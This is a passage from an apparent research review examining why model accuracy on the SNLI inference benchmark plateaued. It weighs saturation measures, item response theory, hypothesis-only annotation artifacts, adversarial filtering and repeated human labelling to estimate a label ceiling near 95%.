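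Saturation's links to benchmark age and test size are both weaker than they sound. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend on its own was not statistically significant. The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes the number of test examples, n. If SNLI's test set were ten times as large and its official top five scores stayed the same, the index would fall from 0.85 to 0.61.

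Several features that might seem to protect against saturation made no clear difference. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, though only four were private. Benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice ones. English-only benchmarks were more saturated than multilingual ones, but they were also 16 months older on average, and Akhtar and colleagues attribute most of the difference to age.

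If narrow language were a major cause of saturation, as the limited-variation explanation holds, the 16 multilingual benchmarks should be less saturated even after allowing for age. The study found no good evidence that they were. The result for templated benchmarks also counts against the explanation, but this evidence is weak because the study included few benchmarks of either kind and measured how closely scores cluster, not the accuracy at which they level off.

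Expert-written benchmarks did appear more resistant to saturation. They were less saturated than others of similar age, and some, such as the puzzle test ARC-AGI, had stayed unsaturated for years. Crowdsourced benchmarks were often saturated, but they were also older. The 40 benchmarks with documented problems, such as wrong labels or leaked test items, were older too, averaging 51.5 months against 30.9 for the rest. SNLI is crowdsourced and older than all 60 benchmarks in the study, so the study gives reason to expect saturation but does not show which of these features was responsible.

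### Item response theory

The methods so far use only total scores, which count every test pair equally. Item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing, uses the answers to individual questions. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In the version with three parameters per question, the probability that a test-taker with ability θ answers correctly is

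p(θ) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the question's difficulty, a is its discrimination, or how sharply the probability of a correct answer rises around that difficulty, and c is the chance that a very weak test-taker guesses correctly. The probability forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against ability, flat at both ends.

Suppose an SNLI pair has difficulty b = 0, discrimination a = 2 and a guessing rate of c = 1/3, because there are three labels. A model with ability 0 gets it right 67% of the time. A model with ability 3 gets it right 99.8% of the time, so a better model can gain at most 0.2 percentage points. The slope of the curve is about 100 times smaller at ability 3 than at ability 0, which makes the pair almost useless for comparing models near ability 3.

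In *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*, Lalor, Wu and Yu (2016) applied this method to SNLI a year after its release, with people as the test-takers. They chose 180 pairs. All five original annotators had agreed on the label for half of these pairs, and four of the five had agreed for the other half. About 1,000 online workers labelled each half. Lalor and colleagues then removed pairs that didn't fit the statistical model or didn't separate able workers from less able ones, which left 124.

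One of the rejected pairs had the premise "A couple is back to back in formal attire" and the hypothesis "Two people are facing away from each other." Its curve was almost flat, so a worker's answer was weak evidence of their ability. Lalor and colleagues could not build any usable scale from the entailment pairs where one annotator had disagreed with the others.

They then tested the LSTM network from the original SNLI paper. It was 96.5% accurate on unanimous entailment pairs, but its estimated ability was only at the 45th percentile of the workers, because nearly everyone found these pairs easy. On contradiction pairs with one dissenting vote, it was 78.9% accurate, but its estimated ability was at the 96th percentile. A high score on SNLI could therefore mean only that the questions were easy.

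In 2021, Vania and colleagues used IRT to compare 29 datasets. They took 18 pretrained models, from small networks trained on a million words to the strongest they could run, and saved five versions of each at different stages of training. This gave 90 answers to every test item. They needed weak and half-trained models because an item's curve can't be estimated from strong models alone.

For each item, they measured the slope of the curve at the ability of the best model, ALBERT-XXL-v2, and called this the locally estimated headroom. The steeper the slope, the more a slightly better model should improve on the item. They scored each dataset by its 75th-percentile headroom, so a dataset scored well if at least a quarter of its items had high headroom.

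By this measure, SNLI, MultiNLI and the small inference dataset CommitmentBank were largely saturated. Many SNLI items combined high discrimination with low difficulty, so they separate weak models from decent ones very well but barely distinguish decent models from excellent ones.

To check whether the headroom estimates depended too heavily on the strongest models of the time, Vania and colleagues fitted the curves again without their top four models. The new headroom scores had a 95.5% correlation with the originals, and SNLI was not among the five datasets whose scores changed most. The method could therefore have predicted SNLI's low headroom before those four models existed.

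Later results are broadly consistent with that prediction of low headroom, which allowed only small gains. RoBERTa-large scored 92.7% on SNLI in their experiments, and the best result since then is two points higher.

However, headroom can't show why an item no longer separates models. An item's curve can be flat near the best model because the item is easy and every good model gets it right, or because it is mislabelled and good models are all marked wrong. The statistical model makes this worse by requiring *a* to be positive, so it cannot represent an item on which better models do worse. It can only fit such an item with a nearly flat curve or an extremely high difficulty, and in both cases the estimated headroom is close to zero.

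Headroom also differs from the distance to human performance. Across the 22 datasets with human scores, headroom had a correlation of only 0.21 with the gap between people and RoBERTa-large. A model may fall far short of human accuracy on a dataset that has few items a slightly better model would get right.

### What a flat record can mean

Flat stretches are common in benchmark records. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision. They sorted 1,079 performance histories into three groups by shape. The record grew steadily in 460, rose quickly and then levelled off in 378, and stayed flat for a time and then jumped in 241.

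SNLI belongs in the second group. Of the 16.5 points gained between its release and 2024, 48% came by the end of 2015 and only 17% after 2019. But the third group shows that a plateau may not be final, because while scores are flat, a benchmark that has reached its ceiling looks the same as one whose scores are about to jump.

Ott and colleagues list three possible reasons why a record levels off: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or the benchmark has reached its inherent ceiling. These are among the rival explanations for SNLI's plateau, and all three could apply to some degree.

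Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, tries to say more about the ceiling by starting from the task itself. If Y is the correct output and X is the input, he defines the reliability ceiling as

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input, and I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. Majumdar divides the rest into a resolvable part, which more information would remove, and a subjective part, which would remain because the right answer depends on the reader.

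Suppose that the three SNLI labels are equally common, and that the correct label for a pair is whatever a randomly chosen reader says. Readers all agree on 90% of pairs and split 60 to 40 between two labels on the rest. Then R* is about 0.94, whereas the accuracy ceiling is 96%, which a model would reach by always choosing the more popular label. Some of the disagreement might be resolvable, for example by telling readers how strictly to interpret the premise. Any disagreement that remained after such instructions would be subjective.

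Majumdar combined the saturation index with the best score on each benchmark. The highly saturated mathematics tests all had nearly perfect top scores. Most writing tests were highly saturated at much lower scores, as were two ambiguous question-answering tests, Natural Questions and QuAC. He takes this as a sign that ambiguous tasks have lower ceilings. That is plausible, but current models could also be worse at those tasks, in which case scores would cluster at a low level only until better models arrived.

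Models with the same score on a saturated test may still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers selected questions that the three best earlier models had all answered correctly, and kept only newer models' correct answers, so that accuracy could not distinguish the models. Another language model acted as a judge and compared the full written solutions in pairs. These comparisons predicted each new model's performance on harder questions with 5.3 times less error than the saturated scores alone. The method was not reliable in every period, and judge models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025.

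This approach could work on SNLI for language models that explain their answers, but not for the classifiers that set the records, because they output only a label or a set of probabilities.

For those classifiers, all these tests use only whether each answer was marked right or wrong. A correct answer to a mislabelled pair is marked wrong, as is an incorrect answer to a properly labelled one, so standard errors, the saturation index and IRT curves can't separate flawed labels from model mistakes. These methods can detect a plateau, but finding its cause requires changing the experiment, for example by collecting new labels, altering the sentences or hiding the premise.

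## Tests that hide the premise or remove the easy examples

The simplest way to look for annotation artifacts in SNLI is to delete the premises and train and test a classifier on the hypotheses alone. This classifier is called a hypothesis-only model. Always choosing the most common label scores 34.3% on the test set. If workers had written their true, possible and false captions in the same way, no hypothesis-only model could reliably beat that score. A higher score means that something in the hypotheses correlates with the label.

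Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, hid the premise from fastText, a basic classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on SNLI, and 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where always guessing the most common label would score about 35%.

If clues determine the label for a share g of the pairs and the classifier guesses the rest, its accuracy is g + (1 − g)/3, because a third of the guesses are right. A score of 67% therefore corresponds to a g of about one half, not two thirds. This is a rough figure, since most real clues only make a label more likely.

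### Where the clues come from

Entailed hypotheses in SNLI tend to replace a specific word with a general one, such as "animal" for a dog or "instrument" for a guitar. Neutral ones tend to add a detail ("tall", "sad", "favorite") or a reason ("because"). Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "sleeping" or "cat". In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) explain that "sleeping" is common because photo captions mostly describe activities, and the easiest way to contradict an activity is to say the person is asleep. "Cat" is probably common because many of the photos show dogs. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions given to the hypothesis writers, which included sample captions about "animals outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

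The length of a hypothesis is also a clue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis has 9 words, while 60% of entailed ones have 7 or fewer. But no single clue helps much. For example, "sleeping" appears in only 3.2% of contradictions, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that workers used many different shortcuts.

Poliak and colleagues tested a network that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on six it beat always guessing the most common label. The gain was largest on SNLI (69.0% against 34.3%), followed by a dataset about the roles of people and things in events (21 points) and MultiNLI (20 points). On the other three of the six, it was between 4 and 7 points. Some of the gain came from ordinary knowledge about the world rather than writing habits. In the dataset about roles, for example, the network could predict that "Experts were sentient" is probably true and "The campaign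 was sentient" probably false.

The network gained nothing on SICK or on MPE, a small dataset built from the same Flickr30k captions as SNLI. For both datasets, people judged ready-made pairs instead of writing a sentence to fit a label. This suggests that the clues in SNLI come from the writing task rather than SNLI's narrow subject matter, although MPE's 10,000 pairs may be too few for a network to learn subtle clues.

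A dataset can contain shortcuts even when a hypothesis-only model scores poorly on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), researchers added one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis, and the label could be worked out only from the pair. A model given both sentences could score 100% using just the code words, but a hypothesis-only model could not detect this shortcut.

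Tests on large language models need even more caution. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which presents an inference dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two 27-billion-parameter models given only the hypothesis scored between 21 and 29 on F1, a measure that balances missed labels against false ones. Given the premise as well, they scored between 77 and 88. But the researchers prompted these models rather than training them on the dataset, so the models had no chance to learn its writers' habits.

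### Easy and hard test pairs

Gururangan and colleagues next split the SNLI test set into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, the roughly one third that it had missed. DIIN, one of the best networks of the time, scored 86.5% on the full test, 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that models rely heavily on artifacts and that researchers had overestimated progress.

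Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, made a stricter split. They searched the training hypotheses for patterns of up to three words, possibly with gaps, that appeared at least 50 times and had the same label more than 80% of the time. For example, hypotheses with "Nobody" followed by two words and a full stop were labelled contradiction 99.8% of the time. A test pair was easy if all its patterns predicted the gold label and hard if they all predicted a different label. They left out pairs with conflicting patterns.

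| Model | Full test (%) | Hard, by fastText (%) | Hard, by patterns (%) | Easy, by patterns (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 69.3 | 58.9 | 97.2 |
| DAM | 85.8 | 72.0 | 62.1 | 97.8 |
| ESIM | 87.6 | 75.2 | 68.2 | 97.7 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 80.3 | 71.2 | 98.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 91.7 | 82.7 | 75.8 | 98.9 |

Better models improved most on the hard pairs, the third of the test set that fastText misclassified when given only the hypothesis. Accuracy on the full test set rose 5.9 points from DAM to RoBERTa-base, and about 60% of that gain came from the hard pairs. Better use of clues in the hypothesis therefore doesn't fully explain the gains that brought SNLI to its plateau. Hypothesis-only accuracy has risen only from 67% with fastText to about 72% with RoBERTa-large.

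Questionable labels also often end up in hard subsets. The wording of a hypothesis tends to suit the label its writer aimed for, so if later annotators overruled that label, a hypothesis-only classifier will often misclassify the pair, which places it in the hard subset. In one hard pair from *HypoNLI*, the premise describes a bare-chested man squeezing his head and arm into a toilet seat. The hypothesis mentions "a gentleman with no chest hair", and the gold label is entailment. The word "no" misleadingly suggests contradiction, but neutral seems the better answer because "bare-chested" means shirtless, not hairless.

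### Removing predictable pairs

The hard subsets are selected using only clues in the hypothesis. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested a filtering method called AFLite on SNLI. AFLite removes any pair whose label a simple classifier can predict, whatever the reason.

AFLite used RoBERTa-large, trained on a random tenth of the SNLI training data, to turn each remaining pair into a list of numbers. It then split those pairs at random 64 times, each time training a linear classifier on 50,000 pairs and testing it on the rest. A pair's predictability was the share of the tests including it in which the classifier got it right. AFLite removed up to 10,000 of the most predictable pairs, provided they scored at least 75%, and repeated the splitting, scoring and removal until fewer than 10,000 qualified. About 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs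 remained.

The table shows accuracy on the development set for models trained and tested on each version of the data. Human accuracy comes from the original annotators' votes.

| | All of SNLI | Random sample for training | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 550,000 | 92,000 | 138,000 | 92,000 |
| RoBERTa-large (%) | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| Hypothesis-only RoBERTa-large (%) | 72.0 | 70.4 | 53.6 | 48.5 |
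| Human accuracy (%) | 88.1 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 77.8 |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by 30 points to 62.6%, and the smaller training set explains about four of those points. Le Bras and colleagues take the fall as evidence that SNLI scores overstate what models can do. They are probably right, but 62.6% is too low an estimate of RoBERTa's ability without artifacts. The filter used RoBERTa's own representation of the pairs to decide which to remove, so the remaining pairs were bound to be hard for RoBERTa. When the filter used ESIM, an older network, RoBERTa was within 3.4 points of human accuracy.

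Some predictable pairs are valid. AFLite removed the pair "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and "A man smiles," which is a correct but easy entailment. Filtering can also create new clues. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that if a filter removes contradictions containing "no," the remaining examples with "no" will mostly be neutral or entailment.

The human error rate nearly doubled after filtering, from 11.9% to 22.2%, which suggests that the filter left a higher share of pairs with disputed labels. One surviving pair is "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" and "A man giving a speech," which has the gold label neutral, though many readers would call it entailment. RoBERTa's error rate rose fivefold, so the filtered data also has a higher share of pairs that people can solve and RoBERTa cannot.

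RoBERTa still reached 88.3% accuracy when trained on the random sample, a sixth of the data. Le Bras and colleagues interpret this as a sign of redundancy, which would fit the limited-variation explanation. But the model's error rate rose from 7.4% to 11.7%, so the other five sixths were not entirely redundant.

### Do models ignore the premise?

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) stresses in a review of such tests that a successful hypothesis-only model shows that a clue exists but doesn't show that other models use it. A model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis may learn to compare them even though it could often label pairs correctly without doing so.

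In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this by editing premises. They selected SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. They moved the girl in the premise from a lush green field to the Sahara, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

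RoBERTa-base averaged 73% accuracy on the 300 edited pairs, against 91% on the normal test. A model that ignored the premise would have got most of the edited pairs wrong, so RoBERTa must have used it. But accuracy varied greatly with the type of edit: it was 90% when a contradiction became an entailment and only 42% when a neutral pair became one. Extra details and reasons in the hypothesis may have led the model to keep predicting neutral even when the new premise supported them.

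In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) used a test that needs no manual editing. They replaced each premise with one from another pair chosen at random, which should make the correct label neutral, and counted how often a model changed its entailment or contradiction answer. Models trained on RTE, a small, older inference dataset, changed their answers at least 97% of the time. Models trained on MultiNLI did so only 47% to 82% of the time, so Srikanth and Rudinger's conclusion does not hold equally for every dataset. GPT-3's rate on MultiNLI fell from 93% to 62% as the number of examples in its prompt rose from zero to nine.

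Elazar and colleagues had to leave SNLI out because its vocabulary was "not diverse enough" for their test, which supports part of the limited-variation claim. Of 50 SNLI pairs with swapped premises, only 70% were actually neutral. The captions mention a man, a woman or a boy so often that two random sentences can seem to describe the same person doing different things, which makes them a contradiction.

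### Can artifacts keep accuracy down?

For artifacts to contribute to the plateau, models must lose points on pairs where the clues mislead. The results in *HypoNLI* allow a rough estimate of that loss. Liu and colleagues give the sizes of the easy and hard sets as 327 and 1,760, but the numbers must be in the wrong order, since patterns that are right more than 80% of the time can't mislead more often than they help. With 327 hard pairs, RoBERTa-base's errors divide as follows:

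| Test pairs | Number | Errors (estimated) | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns point to the gold label | 1,760 | 19 | 1.1 |
| Patterns point elsewhere | 327 | 79 | 24.2 |
| No patterns, or conflicting ones | 7,737 | 717 | 9.3 |
| All | 9,824 | 815 | 8.3 |

Only about a tenth of RoBERTa's errors fall on pairs with misleading patterns. If it did as well on those pairs as on the 7,737 without a clear pattern, it would get about 49 more right and gain half a point. If its accuracy on the easy pairs dropped to that same level, it would get about 144 more wrong and lose a point and a half. Strong clues seem to raise its score more than they lower it. Weaker clues could also lower the score, since about two thirds of RoBERTa's errors fall in the third of pairs that fastText missed. But many of those pairs have no useful clue, and others have disputed labels.

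Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, approached the question through training. They estimated P(y|h), the probability of a pair's label y given only its hypothesis h, and gave the pair the weight

w = 1 / ((1 − ε)P(y|h) + ε)

Pairs whose hypothesis gives away the label count for less, and the constant ε keeps any single pair from counting too much. With ε = 0.1, DIIN's accuracy rose from 73.8% to 76.0% on hard pairs but fell from 93.5% to 87.3% on easy ones. On the full test it fell from 87.0% to 83.6%. The improvement on hard pairs alone would have raised total accuracy by about 0.7 points, close to the half point estimated above for a different model. Both figures are small compared with the roughly seven points between a 93% model and a perfect score.

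Training a model to use the premise doesn't necessarily raise its score either. When Elazar and colleagues added pairs with swapped premises to MultiNLI's training data, T5-large changed its answer 99.7% of the time, up from 71.5%, but its accuracy on the ordinary development set stayed at 89.3%.

Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, gives a much higher estimate, attributing 38.6% of a small model's SNLI errors to artifacts. But the paper reports the accuracy of its hypothesis-only model as both 57.7% and 45.8%, so the estimate is hard to trust. Training that reduced the reliance on artifacts lowered test accuracy from 89.3% to 89.1%.

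### Leakage and saturation across datasets

If artifacts caused plateaus, datasets with more of them should level off at lower accuracy. *PECO* (Saxon, Wang and colleagues, 2021) provides data to check this. It plots ten inference datasets by model accuracy with both sentences and with only one. An ideal benchmark would have low accuracy on both measures, so that models had room to improve and could not guess the label from one sentence, but none of the ten datasets met this standard.

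| Dataset | Best accuracy with both sentences (%) | Accuracy with one sentence (%) | Gain over the most common label (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 93.1 | 71.6 | 37.8 |
| MultiNLI | about 92 | about 60 | 24 |
| SICK | 90.3 | 60.0 | 4.0 |
| CAugNLI (people edited pairs to change the label) | 84.7 | 41.9 | 8.0 |
| ANLI | 58.3 | 48.2 | 14.7 |
| Debiased SNLI (partly machine-written) | 95.6 | 65.3 | 29.8 |

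SNLI leaks the most and has one of the highest accuracies. SICK reaches 90% with hardly any leakage, so high scores don't require artifacts. Across all ten datasets, the correlation between the best accuracy and the gain from a single sentence is only about 0.3, and much of that comes from ANLI. Ten datasets are too few to settle the question, but they show no sign that leakage lowers the accuracy plateau.

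PECO is also a score for finding where a dataset's hypotheses give away their labels. Saxon and colleagues took a trained model's numerical representation of each hypothesis, sorted the hypotheses into 50 clusters and compared the mix of labels in each cluster with the overall mix. The score rises with the number of clusters whose mix is lopsided. SNLI scored 14, about twice as much as MultiNLI. Roughly a third of SNLI's development pairs fell into lopsided clusters, and this share was about the same for difficult pairs, where the model had little confidence in the correct label, as for easy ones.

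### Artifacts as a kind of limited variation

Artifacts arise partly from limited variety, because many workers solve the same task in the same few ways. They also require wording or content to be unevenly distributed across the labels. If "sleeping" appeared equally often in true, possible and false captions, SNLI would be just as repetitive, but the word would not help predict the label.

More varied wording would not necessarily remove these clues. Translators have put MultiNLI's test pairs into 14 other languages. Saxon and colleagues found that a hypothesis-only model trained on the English data still beat always guessing the most common label by 21.7 points on the translations. The translations kept none of the English wording, so part of the clue must lie in what people choose to write about. Changing the writing instructions is another possible remedy, which *Asking Crowdworkers to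 Write Entailment Examples* (2020) tested on a small scale.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) comes closest to a controlled experiment on the writers themselves. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's captions and instructions to three language models from 2023 (GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) and collected about 134,000 training pairs from each. The models were far more repetitive than the crowd workers. The phrases "swimming in a pool" in GPT-4's pairs and "sitting on a bench" in Mistral's each appear more than 10,000 times.

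Hypothesis-only BERT scored between 86% and 96% on the machine-written sets, against 72% on SNLI. A simpler classifier that used only ten words exceeded 60% on each machine-written set but barely beat always guessing the most common label on SNLI, whose clues are spread over many more words. Poor labels can't explain GPT-4's result, because Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each set by hand and agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's. The captions and instructions were the same, but the less varied writing produced an easier test. A model could score higher on it without the premise than the best models of 2015 scored on SNLI with the premise.

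## Repeated human labelling and the ceiling it implies

Artifacts do not explain most of the best models' remaining errors. Wrong or disputed labels could account for many of them, and researchers estimate how many by giving the same pairs to several readers and counting how often the readers agree.

### Agreement among SNLI's annotators

Bowman and colleagues found that all five labels matched for 58% of the checked pairs and that an individual annotator's label matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. They also measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

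Models passed the 89.0% mark in 2017, according to the Stanford NLP Group's table, and the 2024 record is almost six points above it. The gold label is the majority's choice, and a model can predict that choice more reliably than any one member of the group can, so a higher score doesn't mean that models understand captions better than people do.

For example, suppose that 80% of readers would label certain pairs neutral and 20% would label them entailment. The majority label from five readers will be neutral for about 94% of these pairs, so a model that always answers neutral scores 94%. A typical reader scores about 77%, because one time in five they choose entailment. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) cites 2022 simulations by Richie, Grover and Tsui that led to the same conclusion, that agreement between annotators is not the ceiling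 for machine learning.

The 89.0% also overstates the annotators' accuracy, since each annotator's vote helped choose the gold label. In a three-to-two split, removing one of the three winning votes leaves a tie.

Bowman and colleagues also reported that the hypothesis writer's intended label won the vote in 91.2% of the checked pairs, or 93.1% of those with a gold label. Most training pairs have only the writer's label, so four more voters would probably overrule about 7% of them, which is close to the error rate that Proebsting and Poliak found by hand. A model trained on these labels can still score above 93%, because it learns which label similar pairs usually have and can ignore many isolated mistakes.

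### How often five votes find the popular label

The label ceiling depends on how reliably five votes identify the label that most readers would choose. Let p be the share of readers who favour the most popular label, and suppose that all the others favour the same alternative. The popular label becomes the gold label if it gets three, four or five votes, which happens with probability

P(p) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

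With p = 0.6, the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 68%. So when 60% of readers prefer one label, the majority of a five-person panel picks the other about 32% of the time.

A test set contains both easy and disputed pairs. The table gives the ceiling for an illustrative mix.

| Readers who favour the popular label | Chance that it wins the five-vote majority | Share of test pairs | Contribution to the ceiling (points) |
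|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.9% | 60% | 59.9 |
| 80% | 94.2% | 30% | 28.3 |
| 60% | 68.3% | 10% | 6.8 |
| All pairs | | 100% | 95.0 |

In this mix, a reader who always chose the most popular label would score 95.0%. The 10% of pairs with the closest label splits account for 3.2 of the 5 percentage points lost.

The ceiling also depends on the number of votes per pair. It would be 87% with one vote and 96.7% with nine. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* defines the lowest achievable error rate as the average share of readers who would reject the best guess. That definition is right for predicting one random reader's answer, but it overstates the error for a test like SNLI, where five votes decide each label.

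The mix is invented, but it fits SNLI quite well. In *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, Choi (2026) counted the votes in the development set, which was labelled the same way as the test set. Five votes agreed on 5,479 pairs, four on 2,845 and three on 1,507, and 155 pairs had no majority. The first row of the next table shows these counts as shares of the pairs with a majority, and the other rows show the votes that three different mixes would produce.

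| | All five agree (%) | Four agree (%) | Three agree (%) | Ceiling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI development set | 55.7 | 28.9 | 15.3 | |
| 60% of pairs at p = 0.95, 30% at 0.8, 10% at 0.6 | 57.1 | 28.1 | 14.8 | 95.0 |
| 30% of pairs at p = 1, 70% at 0.82 | 56.0 | 28.8 | 15.3 | 96.9 |
| 82.5% of pairs at p = 0.92, 17.5% at 0.5 | 55.5 | 29.1 | 15.4 | 90.9 |

All three mixes fit, yet their ceilings differ by six points. Five votes per pair are too few to tell them apart, because a three-to-two split may come from two careless answers on an easy pair or from readers who are evenly divided. The record accuracy of 94.7% makes the lowest ceiling implausible, since no model could reliably predict the votes of evenly divided readers.

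The assumption of a single alternative label also affects the ceiling. If 60% of readers favour one label for a pair and the rest divide equally between the other two, a fifth of such pairs will have no majority, and researchers leave those out of the test. The popular label would have the majority in 85% of the remaining pairs, which would raise the first mix's ceiling to about 97%. Narrowing the range requires many more votes on the same pairs.

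### More votes on the same pairs

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether disagreement is just noise. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and asked 50 online workers per pair to rate how likely the hypothesis was, using a slider from definitely false to definitely true. Removing unreliable workers and unclear pairs left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

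If disagreement were noise, the ratings of a pair should form a single bell curve around the right answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted both a single curve and a combination of several curves to most of each pair's ratings, then tested both on the ten ratings they had held back. For 20% of the pairs, the combination included a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. Where the two methods differed, the combination nearly always predicted the held-back ratings better. On these pairs, readers had split into two groups, and collecting more ratings would not have produced a consensus. Most of the other pairs had a single consensus.

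To compare the ratings with the original labels, they divided the slider into thirds. The new majority label matched SNLI's for 79 of the 100 pairs. The test set's labels are probably much more reliable than this figure suggests, because these pairs came from the training set and rating a pair on a slider is a different task from judging whether a statement is "definitely true". BERT matched the original labels on 89 of the pairs, apparently because it had learned SNLI's labelling conventions, including some that the new raters didn't share.

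Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new votes per pair, keeping the three standard labels. Workers first had to pass a short test on pairs that almost everyone labels the same way, and about one in ten of their later questions was a hidden check of the same kind. The new majority label differed from the old one on 378 of the 1,514 SNLI pairs (25%).

Nie and colleagues chose only development pairs whose gold label had won with three of the five votes, so these pairs were not a random sample. Choi checked this rule against the original data and found that 1,507 of the pairs had three of five votes, while the other seven had only four labels, three of them matching. If 25% of all SNLI labels were wrong, the ceiling would be about 75%, almost 20 points below the existing record. The 378 changes are 3.8% of all development pairs with a gold label.

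Choi's study shows another way selection can mislead. In ChaosNLI, hypotheses with words such as "no", "few" or "most" seemed to produce more disagreement than others, but this difference disappeared in the full SNLI development set.

The 378 changes help to choose between the possible ceilings. The mix with a 95.0% ceiling predicts that a large panel would overturn 26% of the labels that won with three votes, which is close to the actual 25%. The mix with a 96.9% ceiling predicts 18%, and the one with a 90.9% ceiling predicts 38%. Dividing the minority votes between two labels also gives a ceiling of about 97%, and predicts about 20%.

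Nie and colleagues' pilot study provides another check on the 95.0% mix. They collected 50 new votes on each of 100 SNLI pairs whose original five labels all matched. The average entropy of the votes was 0.31, where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means an even split between two labels. For the ChaosNLI pairs it was 0.80. The mix predicts 0.37 and 0.78. An entropy of 0.31 corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6, so even pairs whose first five labels matched usually have a few dissenters once enough people vote.

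### An estimate of SNLI's ceiling

No one appears to have relabelled the whole SNLI test set with a large panel, so any estimate of its ceiling has to combine partial results. ChaosNLI implies that at least 3.8% of the labels don't match the majority opinion, but it doesn't cover labels that won with four or five votes. In the 95.0% mix, a large panel would overturn about 3.4% of the four-vote labels and 0.2% of the unanimous ones. These add about one point, for a total of 4.9% and a ceiling of about 95%.

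This estimate could be off by a point or more, partly because the two groups of annotators had different instructions. SNLI's annotators knew that the sentences described photos, while ChaosNLI's judged a "statement" given a "context". *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* describes how a difference in labelling conditions can distort the ceiling for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos. The original labels effectively came from people who saw the full-size images, while the people who relabelled them saw only the shrunken versions and were less certain, which made the best achievable accuracy look lower than it was.

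One ChaosNLI pair may show a similar shift. The premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. A random panel of five from the new group would have a majority for entailment only about 0.3% of the time. The old label may be a rare accident, since a set of 10,000 pairs should contain some. But people who imagine a photo of the woman may also be more likely to assume that her headphones are playing.

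The original votes weren't fully independent either, because the hypothesis's writer cast one of the five and a small group of workers cast most of the others.

A model's errors on the ChaosNLI pairs show how much flawed labels lower its measured accuracy. RoBERTa-large matched 74.9% of the old labels and 78.7% of the new ones. If it always chose either the old or the new majority label on the 378 changed pairs, it chose the new one for about 218 and the old one for about 160. Le Bras and colleagues measured 92.6% accuracy for RoBERTa-large on the full development set, which means about 728 errors. Nie and colleagues also trained their RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI, so combining the two results gives only a rough breakdown of those errors.

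| Development pairs | Number | RoBERTa-large's errors (estimated) | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes, label overturned by the new panel | 378 | 218 | 58 |
| Three votes, label confirmed | 1,136 | 162 | 14 |
| Four or five votes | 8,328 | 348 | 4 |
| All | 9,842 | 728 | 7.4 |

More than half of the errors fall on the 15% of pairs with the narrowest majorities. In about 30% of the errors, the model's prediction matched the new majority label but not the benchmark's label. This is good evidence that flawed labels lower scores.

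But correcting the labels would raise RoBERTa-large's score by only about 0.6 points, because the model would gain the 218 pairs but lose the 160 on which it had predicted the overturned label.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the record holder can still improve. If 4.9% of the test labels are flawed and the model reproduces them as often as RoBERTa-large does, about 280 of its 520 errors are correct answers to flawed pairs. The other 240 are real mistakes, on about 2.6% of the properly labelled pairs.

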